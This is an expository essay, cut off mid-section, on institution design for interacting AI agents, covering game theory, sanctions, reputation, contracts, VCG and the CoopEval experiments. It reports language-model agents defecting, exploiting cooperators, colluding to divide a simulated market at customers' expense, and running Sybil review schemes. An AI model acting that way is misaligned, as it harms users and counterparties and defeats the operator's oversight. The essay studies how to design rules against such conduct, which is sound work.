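# Designing Institutions for AI Agents: Assuming Self-Interest or Relying on Prosocial Dispositions

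## The design question and the concepts it uses

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, and most now run on large language models. They increasingly deal with one another as well as with people, buying services, dividing up jobs, and sharing computers and data. Whoever writes the rules for these dealings has to assume something about how the agents will behave.

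Suppose agents from several companies trade services on an online platform. One agent translates documents, another checks code, a third books freight, and all of them rely on a single database that slows down for everyone when too many agents query it at once. The operator did not build the agents and does not know what their owners have told them to do. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes a similar imagined ecosystem and lists what can go wrong when each agent does what is individually best, including free-riding, exploitation, collusion and deceptive bargaining. None of this requires a malicious agent, since an agent that floods the database with queries may be serving its own user well.

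The operator could plan for the worst by metering every query, demanding deposits and auditing the work that agents deliver. Or it could keep the rules light and trust the agents to hold back when the database is busy and to describe their services honestly, as many people would. Metering and audits cost money and slow trade even if the agents would have behaved well without them, while light rules leave the platform open to any agent that takes advantage of them. Such a set of rules, together with any monitoring and sanctions that back it, is an institution, and the assumption about how agents will behave shapes nearly everything else in its design.

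### Knaves and good citizens

Political thinkers argued about whether to assume self-interest long before computers existed. The classic case for assuming it comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*. Hume wrote that when contriving a system of government, every man "ought to be supposed a knave", somebody who acts only from private interest. The rules should then make serving the public good in the knave's interest. Without such rules, citizens are protected only by their rulers' good will, which Hume considered no security at all. Political theorists still use "knave" for a purely self-interested actor, and "knight" for a public-spirited one.

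Hume did not believe that people are in fact knaves. He admitted that it seems strange for a maxim to be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and gave two reasons why this one could be. First, concern for their honour restrains people who act alone, but it restrains members of a party much less, because the party will approve of whatever serves its common interest. Second, assemblies decide by majority, so if most members act from self-interest, the whole body acts as though nobody in it cared about the public. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, restate the argument in terms of reputation. A cheat whose victim can identify him suffers the full loss of reputation himself. In a large group that loss is spread over all the members, so each suffers only a small part of it. On this reading the maxim is as much about settings as about character, and a person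 who is safe to trust in one setting may not be in another.

Farrant and Paganelli also work out what a designer loses by guessing wrong about people's motives. If the rules assume people are knaves and they are, the assumption makes nobody worse off. If people are public-spirited, those rules are either superfluous or somewhat wasteful. Rules that assume public spirit produce the best possible outcome if people are public-spirited, but a very bad one if they are knaves. This asymmetry is a good reason for caution even if the designer doesn't have a low opinion of people.

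The rival view is much older. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that legislators make citizens good by forming habits in them, and that success at this separates a good government from a bad one. People become just by doing just things, as builders learn to build by building. In Book 10 he concedes that most people respond to punishment rather than to a sense of what is noble, and he wants laws to cover the whole of life. Both traditions therefore have room for penalties, but Aristotle's legislator uses law to try to change the citizen, while Hume's takes the citizen's motives as given and steers them.

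*Nicolò Machiavelli and the Origins of Mechanism Design* (Bowles, 2014) traces the pessimistic approach from Machiavelli through Hume to modern economics. Bowles points out that its founders assumed self-interest because they thought ethics alone could not govern large numbers of strangers, not because they thought it described people. He worries that rules written for knaves may fail to draw on people's better motives and may even weaken them, an effect economists call crowding out. If he is right, the tally of losses above makes pessimism look better than it is, because it assumes that rules don't affect motives.

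### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Game theory makes the problem precise. Suppose two agents on the platform, A and B, agree to exchange work. Each can cooperate by doing its job properly or defect by handing over shoddy work. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent or for the user it serves. In each cell of the table below, A's payoff comes first.

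| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for A either way, so in game theory terms it strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for B. Two agents that care only about their own payoffs therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

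This is the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by the order of its payoffs. Exploiting a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 follow this order.

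Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. If both agents are defecting, one that switches to cooperation sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to defection raises its payoff from 3 to 5. An equilibrium can therefore be stable and still give every agent less than another outcome would, as mutual defection does here.

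A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, use a slightly broader definition. They call a dilemma strict when an agent does better by defecting whatever the others do, as above, and partial when this is true only in some cases. Their example of a partial dilemma is the stag hunt, in which hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter joins in. A selfish hunter who trusts the other to join in will therefore cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help, because an agent gains the most by defecting against a partner who cooperates.

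With more than two agents, the standard example is the public goods game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player version with payoffs equivalent to these. Each player has one unit and either keeps it or puts it in a common pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally among all three players, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes a unit gets only half a unit of it back, so keeping it is always better for that player, but the group as a whole gets one and a half units. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 1.5 units. If nobody does, each has 1. A lone free-rider ends up with 2 and the two contributors with 1 each, while a lone contributor ends up with 0.5.

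The platform's database poses much the same problem. An agent that holds back a query does all the waiting itself, but everyone gets the faster service that results.

### Changing the payoffs or changing the agents

One way out of the dilemma is to change the payoff for defecting. Suppose the operator fines any agent that delivers shoddy work. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 5 minus the fine, against 3 for cooperating, and defecting on a defector yields 1 minus the fine, against 0 for cooperating. Any fine above 2 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases, so two perfect knaves will do honest work for each other. This works only if the operator can tell shoddy work from good work.

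Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested agents produce an outcome the designer wants. Much of the theory deals with cases where the designer lacks information that the agents have. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), an introduction to the work behind that year's economics prize, credits Leonid Hurwicz with defining a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The platform could run its database this way, with each agent reporting how urgent its query is and a rule assigning places in the queue. If the rule simply favours urgent queries, every agent has a reason to exaggerate. Hurwicz called a mechanism "incentive compatible" if telling the truth is in each agent's own interest.

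The other way out is to have agents that want something different. Prosociality is a disposition to give weight to others' welfare, or to cooperate and tell the truth at some cost to oneself. Huang and colleagues put a number on it. In their model an agent maximises

V = u + λW,

where u is the agent's own payoff, W is the sum of everybody's payoffs (its own included), and λ (lambda) is the weight the agent puts on that sum. An agent with λ = 0 is purely self-interested.

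In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare is 6 when both agents cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Facing a cooperator, an agent gets 3 + 6λ from cooperating and 5 + 5λ from defecting, so it cooperates only if λ is above 2. Facing a defector, it gets 5λ from cooperating and 1 + 2λ from defecting, so it cooperates if λ is above one third. An agent with λ = 1, which cares as much about the total as about its own payoff, will therefore cooperate with a defector but exploit a cooperator (10 against 9). A little prosociality is not enough to make mutual cooperation stable in this game, because cooperation is the best choice whatever the partner does only if λ is above 2.

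### What a language model inherits

An agent's λ might come from someone who trained or instructed it for the job at hand. Inherited prosociality is whatever prosociality a language model has without such training or instruction. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, and in that text people keep promises, return favours and feel bad about cheating, but they also lie, haggle and take revenge. The model can then reproduce any of these patterns. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, makes some patterns more likely than others, and the prompt changes those likelihoods again.

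This claim is about behaviour. It means that the model cooperates or tells the truth when doing so lowers its payoff, and it implies nothing about whether the model feels sympathy or anything else. The word "inherited" also needs care, because a model's choices alone do not show whether its habit of cooperating came from human writing or from later training to be helpful.

Early experiments give little support for relying on models' prosocial dispositions. Huang and colleagues had five models play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, with no instruction to be selfish or generous, and estimated the λ that best fitted each model's choices. The estimate was 4.1 or higher for GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, and at or near zero for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-4o's exact figure is hard to estimate because its choices were the most random of the five, but Tewolde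 also reports that GPT-4o was the only one of six models that sometimes cooperated when no special rules were in place.

Prompts affected the agents' behaviour far more than the models' own dispositions did. Huang and colleagues tested agents in a harder version of the prisoner's dilemma, where they could also secretly slack off, and scored how well their play served total welfare on a scale from 0 to 100. With no contract between the agents, the five models averaged 9.2 when they weren't told what to maximise, 99.5 when told to maximise the group's total, and zero when told to maximise their own payoff. This helps a designer who writes all the prompts, but where users write their own, they can make an agent ruthless just as easily.

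### Who controls the agents

Much therefore depends on whether one party controls all the agents. A company that runs a fleet of its own agents in its own warehouse has a closed population. It can try to make the agents prosocial by choosing the model, training it further, writing every prompt and testing the whole fleet before deployment.

A group of well-aligned agents will still need rules. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents which are each well aligned can still do harm together, for instance by overusing a resource or by punishing one another in an escalating chain. It calls the tools and finite resources that agents share "artificial commons", and it urges researchers to test a model inside the institution it will work in as well as by itself.

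The platform with the overloaded database has an open population, meaning that it admits agents its operator did not build. The operator chooses the rules but has little or no control over λ. Tewolde's objection to relying on prosociality is mostly about this situation. Nobody can assume that every participant in an open system has received the same moral instruction, or that agents will still follow an instruction to sacrifice payoff once developers optimise them harder. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even a single defector can bring about a collapse among prosocial agents, and they suggest that agents might inspect each other's source code for a prosocial component before agreeing to work together. A platform that turned away any agent without one would be somewhere between open and closed, as many real systems probably will be.

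Tewolde and colleagues want to redesign the interaction so that cooperation is in the interest of even an agent that cares only about its own payoff. Huang and colleagues also want to change the agents. They argue that when rules cannot distinguish all the situations that matter, self-interested agents will still produce a loss that sufficiently prosocial agents could avoid.

The two camps' slogans exaggerate their disagreement. Zhijing Jin is an author of both papers, Huang and colleagues agree that well-designed mechanisms are necessary, and Tewolde grants that prosocial prompting and training can help where providers and users choose to adopt them. They disagree mainly about how much of the agents' conduct an operator can observe and write into a rule, and how far anyone can rely on the character of agents that somebody else built.

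## Rules that make cooperation pay for self-interested agents

A fine above 2 makes two knaves do honest work for each other, provided that the operator catches every piece of shoddy work. Operators rarely catch everything, so the fine usually has to be larger. Let p be the probability that the operator catches a defection, S the penalty, and g what the agent gains by defecting. A self-interested agent has no reason to defect if

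pS ≥ g.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. If the operator catches a quarter of all defections, the penalty must be at least 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8. At exactly 8 the agent breaks even, so a cautious operator would set it slightly higher. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to design sanctions for language-model agents, and its penalty includes both fines and the income an agent expects to lose while suspended.

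The penalty can be smaller if catching a cheat also undoes the gain. For example, a platform that holds payments in escrow could refund the buyer when a job fails an audit. The cheat would then keep its gain of 2 only if it isn't caught, so the condition becomes pS ≥ (1 − p)g and the minimum penalty drops from 8 to 6. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for keeping supply-chain records honest, treats the stricter condition, which requires the higher penalty, as the safer target. Both conditions assume an agent that is indifferent to risk and considers only the current transaction.

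### What a penalty requires

To deter defection, the operator has to observe it, connect it to an identity that the agent can't simply drop, and have something to take away from the agent. Suppose a new account costs 1 and the old one is worth nothing to its owner. An agent fined 8 will abandon the account and open another, so the real penalty is 1. Since the agent gains 2 by defecting, even perfect detection would not deter it.

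*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings in business. In each period, the agent can work honestly and keep its reputation, or steal some of the money it handles and restart from a worse position. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also attracts more business and therefore more money to steal. If the agent can rebuild its reputation quickly and nobody can pursue its owner, reputation alone may not keep it honest.

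A deposit that the platform can confiscate adds to an agent's loss from misconduct and doesn't depend on the agent's future plans. However, honest agents have to put up the deposit too. In Gatta and colleagues' model, larger deposits make misconduct less attractive but honest operation more expensive.

### Repetition and reputation

Agents that deal with the same partner repeatedly can punish defection without an operator's help. Suppose that after each exchange another follows with probability δ, and that both agents play grim trigger, cooperating until one of them defects and then defecting forever. An agent that defects gains 2 immediately but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The expected loss from those rounds is 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 when δ is at least one half. With δ = 0.8, the loss is 8, four times the gain.

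Each agent only needs to remember what its partner did, and the penalty for defecting is losing the partner's future cooperation. The arrangement collapses if both agents know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. Defecting in the round before then carries no penalty either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Under grim trigger, one mistake also ends cooperation for good. On a large platform, two agents may never meet twice, so neither could punish the other for defecting.

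Reputation deals with that last problem by letting strangers see how an agent has behaved. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a game in which a donor can pay a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, and each donor becomes a recipient in the next round. If only the two of them see what the donor did, the only stable outcome is that nobody ever donates. If everybody can see it, or recipients report it publicly, donating can be stable as long as

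γ ≥ c/b,

where γ (gamma) is the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff compared with this one's. A donor pays c now to keep its good name and receives b a round later, which is worth γb to it today. If a donation costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, γ must be at least one third. A known final round ruins this arrangement as well, even if the public record is perfect.

An agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat is helping to enforce the rules, but a bare list of its actions shows only a defection. Tewolde and colleagues describe a labelling rule that avoids this problem. Every agent starts out "good" and becomes "bad" only by defecting when all its partners were good. To apply the rule, an observer needs to know who the agent's partners were and how they had behaved towards their own partners, so the history it must read grows quickly.

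Reputation also depends on honest reviews, and in one live system many reviews look suspect. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries in which AI agents on public blockchains list their identities and rate one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of these registries, flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as Sybils (multiple identities controlled by one party). According to *AgentValve* (2026), the median fee for filing a manipulative rating on Ethereum is $0.055. Discarding the suspect reviews would leave 15.8% to 86.8% of rated agents with no reviews, depending on the blockchain.

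New identities are easy to create on other platforms as well as on blockchains. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or close to 90 agents per person. Some of those people may have had good reasons to run so many, but a reputation system that counted each agent's opinion separately would be easy to manipulate. Operators of centralised platforms can limit the problem by verifying payment details or business credentials, which ties each account to a person or business that can't switch to a new identity so easily.

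### Mediation and contracts

A mediator is a third party that follows a public plan to act for any agent that delegates its decision. In a prisoner's dilemma between agents A and B, a good plan is to cooperate for both if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets a payoff of 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B acts for itself, A gets the same payoff by delegating as by defecting. A therefore never does worse by delegating, whatever it believes about B.

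The mediator needs to know who has delegated, but not how anyone has behaved in the past. It also doesn't need to catch cheats among the agents it acts for, because it carries out their actions itself. However, agents must hand over control to somebody they trust, which is only possible for tasks that a third party can perform or direct. The mediator also needs a suitable plan for when some agents don't delegate. If it cooperated even for an agent that delegated alone, a partner that stayed out could defect and collect 5, leaving the delegator with 0. In a larger group, if the mediator cooperates only when everybody delegates, one holdout can block cooperation for all.

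Contracts leave the decision with the agents and change what each choice pays. Suppose A and B sign an agreement that whoever defects pays the other 3. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now better for each agent whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 has this effect, and the payment goes to the injured partner, unlike a fine. The contract takes effect only if both agents accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that payments each side promises on its own do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

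A contract requires someone who can see what the agents did and move money between them, so it cannot govern actions that nobody can observe. It also requires payoffs that one agent can transfer to another, and many benefits cannot be transferred.

Language-model agents can write such agreements themselves, with mixed results. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the right colour for each move. Agents often lacked the colours they needed and had to rely on a partner's promise to provide a chip for a later move. Without contracts, partners failed to keep 32% of these promises, by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% to 94% across models. When software enforced the agreed transfers, the pairs' joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of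 the maximum.

The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with contracts in code, 61% with no contract, and 46% with contracts in ordinary language that another model interpreted at each turn. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer additional trades, often reasoning that the contract already covered them, although it usually didn't cover enough moves. Wyse and colleagues caution that code contracts may do less well where agents can't foresee every outcome.

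### What theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any one-off game with finitely many players and actions in which everybody chooses at the same time and some combination of actions gives every player a strictly higher payoff than a particular Nash equilibrium does. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, since it gives each agent 3 instead of 1. Mediation and contracting can deliver those higher payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition can do so too if δ is high enough, and so can reputation if, in addition, agents see complete histories that include their partners' partners.

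In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no agent would gain by departing from its plan at any point in the game, including points that the plans would never reach. This rules out empty threats, meaning threats that an agent would not want to carry out. If agents see only their partners' own actions, or only the last few rounds, the theorem guarantees only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which can rest on such threats.

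The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that agents will reach it. Under these mechanisms, it is still an equilibrium for every agent to defect and reject any contract offered. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents reach the better outcome.

### The CoopEval experiments

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, tests the same models on the same games under each mechanism. The six models, from 2024 and 2025, are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every model was instructed to maximise its own points.

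The main results come from four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2 and the other gets that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, while the partner decides whether to share the returns.

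Every possible line-up of models played three times, except under reputation, where partners changed each round. This produced more than 50,000 decisions. Repeated games continued after each round with probability 0.8, and agents saw the last three rounds. For contracts and mediation, each agent proposed a design, all of them voted, and the winning design applied. One version of reputation, Reputation−, showed a partner's recent interactions. The other, Reputation+, also showed those of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.

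In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 the payoff when everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 | not available |
| Reputation− | 0.321 | not available |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracting recovered about 80% of what the agents could have gained by cooperating, while the fuller version of reputation recovered less than a quarter. Mechanisms ranked next to each other have overlapping margins of error, so the exact order is less certain than the gap between the best and worst mechanisms.

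Results also varied between games. On the same scale, repetition scored about 0.89 in the trust game and 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only about 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. Contracting scored between about 0.71 and 0.88 in all four, but some models benefited more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

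The last column of the table estimates what would happen if users moved to whichever models earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, in which models that do better than average against the current population gain a larger share of it at each step. They started with equal shares and ran 1,000 steps. They could not do this for reputation because partners changed constantly, so there were no fixed match-ups to compare.

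With no mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, which cooperated occasionally, and the score fell almost to zero. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the score rose almost to 1. Agents that failed to cooperate earned less under these rules, so their share shrank and the remaining agents met more cooperative partners. A model that did well early could still do badly later, as Qwen3-30B did in one public goods run with contracts, falling from the second-best score to the second-worst. The calculation changes only how common each of the six models is, so it does not show what would happen if a developer trained a new agent to exploit the rules.

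### Why similar guarantees gave different results

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what the rules change and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs. With a mediator, the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, the agent has to read a history, work out what it predicts and choose a response.

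Contracts also require each agent to assume less about the others than repetition or reputation does. Once a well-designed contract is in force, cooperating is an agent's best choice even if its partner defects. Under repetition or reputation, cooperating is best only if the agent expects others to reward it later, so one confused or pessimistic agent can do more damage, especially in a group of three.

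The models' behaviour fits this explanation. Under reputation, 58% of their recorded reasoning dealt with uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, which defeats the purpose of a good record. More history did not help either. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked somewhat better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

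Contracts and mediation, by contrast, needed only one agent to make a good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that models proposed would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. Mediation scored lower than contracting partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not delegate consistently, even when a good mediator was available. Selection reduced the share of such agents, which helps explain why mediation caught up with contracting.

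These scores apply to the particular versions that CoopEval tested. Voting on a single design probably helped contracts and mediation, while the reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour. Zhu and colleagues got much better results from reputation by letting recipients post public comments about donors, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The four reasoning models they tested never donated without these comments and donated between 69% and 100% of the time with them. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the comments with unexplained ones and zeros.

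The comments also held up fairly well against lies. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the other agents compared the comments with their own experience and earned more than the liars. Their game differed from CoopEval's and gave much more weight to the future, so the scores are not directly comparable. Two liars are also a much milder test than a registry where most reviewers may be fake.

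### Rules that work whoever built the agents

The best argument for designing around self-interest is that an operator can do it without knowing who built the agents or what their owners told them. A contract that makes defection unprofitable applies to every agent that signs it, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues stress that their deterrence condition holds for agents that have absorbed no norms. In CoopEval, the models most often justified their choices by citing their own payoffs and reasoning about equilibria. Under rules like these, an agent that gets better at pursuing its own interest should become more reliable.

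Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared enforcement with a written rule in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. Left alone, they often divided the market so that each dominated one product. The institution was meant to prevent this cooperation, which came at customers' expense. The models came from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some pairs used two copies of one model, and others used models from different companies. The researchers tested each set of rules in 90 runs.

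With no rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a written prohibition to the firms' prompts did not reliably reduce collusion. Under the third regime, software monitored public quantities and prices and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines, then suspension, but firms could regain good standing. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. Average collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, so milder forms remained common. Part of the effect may come from the notices firms received each round about their status and possible penalties.

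The written prohibition failed, while Huang and colleagues found that a prompt could make agents almost perfectly cooperative. Their prompt replaced the agent's goal with the group's total payoff, whereas the firms in the market still had a profit motive and were told not to act on it. The second situation is more likely on an open platform, because the operator can publish a code of conduct but the agent's owner sets its goal.

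This market was also easy to police, because it had only two firms with fixed identities and all the information the software needed was public. An operator who can't judge the quality of a translation or a piece of code has a much lower p, and must demand a larger penalty or pay for better audits. Operators can learn some of what they need to know, such as how urgent an agent's query really is, only from the agent's own report, and rules that make truthful reports worthwhile can lose money.

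## What it costs to make lying unprofitable

Suppose three agents on the platform, A, B and C, must decide whether to buy a shared tool. It costs 90, and they would split the bill equally. The tool is worth 50 to A, 45 to B and 5 to C, but each agent knows only its own figure. After each paid its share of 30, A would gain 20, B would gain 15 and C would lose 25. Together they would gain 10, so the group should buy.

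The simplest procedure is to ask each agent for its net gain and buy if the total is above zero. Honest agents would reach the right decision, but self-interested agents might not, because nothing penalizes exaggeration. C could block the purchase by reporting a loss of 1,000, A could reverse that by reporting a gain of 2,000, and the outcome would depend on who reported the most extreme number.

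### A tax that makes honesty pay

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, takes its name from the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It removes the reason to exaggerate by charging each agent for its influence on the decision:

1. Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it.
2. The operator chooses the outcome with the highest reported total.
3. For each agent in turn, the operator works out which outcome would have been best for the others if that agent had not taken part.
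4. The agent pays the difference between what the others would have had then and what they have now, going by their reports.

An agent that doesn't change the decision pays no tax. In the example, B and C's net gains add up to −10, so without A they would not buy the tool and would have 0. A's participation leaves them 10 worse off, so A pays a tax of 10. A and C's net gains add up to −5, so B pays 5 for the same reason. A and B would buy the tool without C, so C pays nothing.

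| Agent | Value | Net gain | Tax | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **B** | 45 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| **C** | 5 | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| **Total** | 100 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

No agent can do better by lying. A pays 10 whenever the group buys the tool, however large a gain it reports, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. If A's true gain were only 8, the group should not buy, and A would have to pay a tax of 10 to force a purchase worth 8 to it. C could block the purchase by reporting a loss of more than 35, but it would then pay a tax of 35 to avoid a loss of 25. VCG is strategyproof, which means that no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

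The general argument is short. Let v(x) be an agent's own value for outcome x, O(x) the total that the others report for it, and x* the outcome the operator chooses. The agent's tax is max O(x) − O(x*), so its payoff is

v(x*) + O(x*) − max O(x).

The agent cannot affect the last term. The first two add up to the group's total, which the operator is already trying to maximise, so the agent does best by giving the operator accurate information. The tax therefore gives a knave the same interest in the total that a fully prosocial agent would have without it.

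The bottom row of the table shows that the tool creates a gain of 10 but the taxes come to 15. If that money leaves the group, its members end up 5 worse off than if nobody had suggested buying a tool. Three honest agents would have reported the same numbers, paid no tax and kept the whole 10. It is harder to say whether partly honest agents could manage with a smaller tax. The money need not be wasted if a seller or a public treasury can receive it, but a group of agents sharing a tool may have neither, in which case the taxes are what economists call "money burning".

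Refunding the tax in equal shares gives the agents a reason to lie. If they all report honestly, each gets back 5. If C instead reports a loss of 34 when its real loss is 25, the group still buys the tool, because the reported total is 1, but A's tax rises to 19 and B's to 14. The total tax is then 33, so C gets back 11, which is 6 more than it would get by reporting honestly. A and B have similar reasons to misreport.

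### What no rule can achieve

A better formula would not remove the problem entirely. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no rule can be strategyproof, efficient and budget-balanced at once. Efficient means the rule always picks the outcome with the highest total value, and budget-balanced means payments among the agents add up to zero. The theorem applies when each agent's payoff is its value for the outcome minus what it pays, and the designer can't rule out any values in advance.

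The designer therefore has to give something up, which in VCG is budget balance. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) studies rules under which the money stays inside the group but some decisions are bad. It shows that any such rule must ignore at least one agent's values if it is strategyproof, doesn't use chance and treats all the options alike. This agent, called the "sink", receives the taxes that the others pay.

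In the tool example, if C were the sink, A and B would buy the tool and the group would keep its gain of 10. If A or B were the sink, the other two would decide not to buy, and the group would gain 0. Choosing the sink at random gives an average gain of 3.3, which is less than 10 but better than losing 5. Ignoring one agent matters less in larger groups, and Nath and Sandholm find that the worst-case loss per agent shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of agents.

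A designer can also settle for a weaker guarantee, that telling the truth is each agent's best choice on average as long as the others are truthful too. If everyone knows how likely each possible value is, there are rules that meet this guarantee, are efficient and balance the budget. However, an operator that admits strangers' agents may not know those probabilities, and some agents may expect to lose by taking part.

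If agents are free to stay away, it is hard to make lying unprofitable even in a sale between two parties. Suppose A owns a dataset that is worth 40 to A and 60 to B. A sale would create a gain of 20, but A has a reason to overstate its valuation and B has a reason to understate its own. The VCG approach charges B 40 and pays A 60, so that neither agent's report affects its own price. A third party has to supply the missing 20, which is the entire gain from the trade.

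Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule avoids this problem in general. They considered one buyer and one seller, whose values for an object are private and independent, and assumed that either might value it more. No rule can then guarantee every worthwhile trade if participation is voluntary and nobody provides a subsidy, even if honesty only has to be the best policy on average. A fixed price of 50 would give neither side a reason to lie and would need no subsidy or forced participation, but it would prevent a sale if the seller valued the object at 55 and the buyer at 70. The designer must accept such missed trades, pay a subsidy or force agents to take part.

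The theorem also assumes that agents value money in the simple way described above. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* gives natural examples in which efficient trade is possible without that assumption. The loss tends to shrink in large markets, where no single buyer or seller has much influence over the price.

Without payments, the designer has even fewer ways to make lying unprofitable. Suppose five agents vote on which of three tools to adopt, with ties broken alphabetically. Two agents vote for tool X and two for tool Y. The fifth likes Z best and X least. If it votes honestly for Z, X wins the tie, but if it votes for Y, Y wins, which it prefers.

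Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every reasonable voting rule has this weakness. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) states the theorem for rules that always name a single winner, don't use chance, and allow each of at least three options to win. Such a rule can be strategyproof for all possible preferences only if it is a dictatorship, in which one voter's ranking decides the outcome. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) derived this from a broader result about games in which a player's best choice never depends on what the others do.

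The designer can restrict the vote to two options, where majority rule is strategyproof, or tolerate some strategic voting. Adding chance helps only to a limited extent. With more than two options, a strategyproof lottery that never selects an option everybody likes less than another must amount to picking one voter at random and adopting that voter's favorite. Universities and other institutions use procedures of this kind to allocate scarce places.

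### Getting most of the money back

VCG is often better than it looks in the tool example. A refund gives an agent no reason to lie as long as the agent's own report doesn't affect the refund it gets, and the other agents' reports may be enough to predict most of the money collected.

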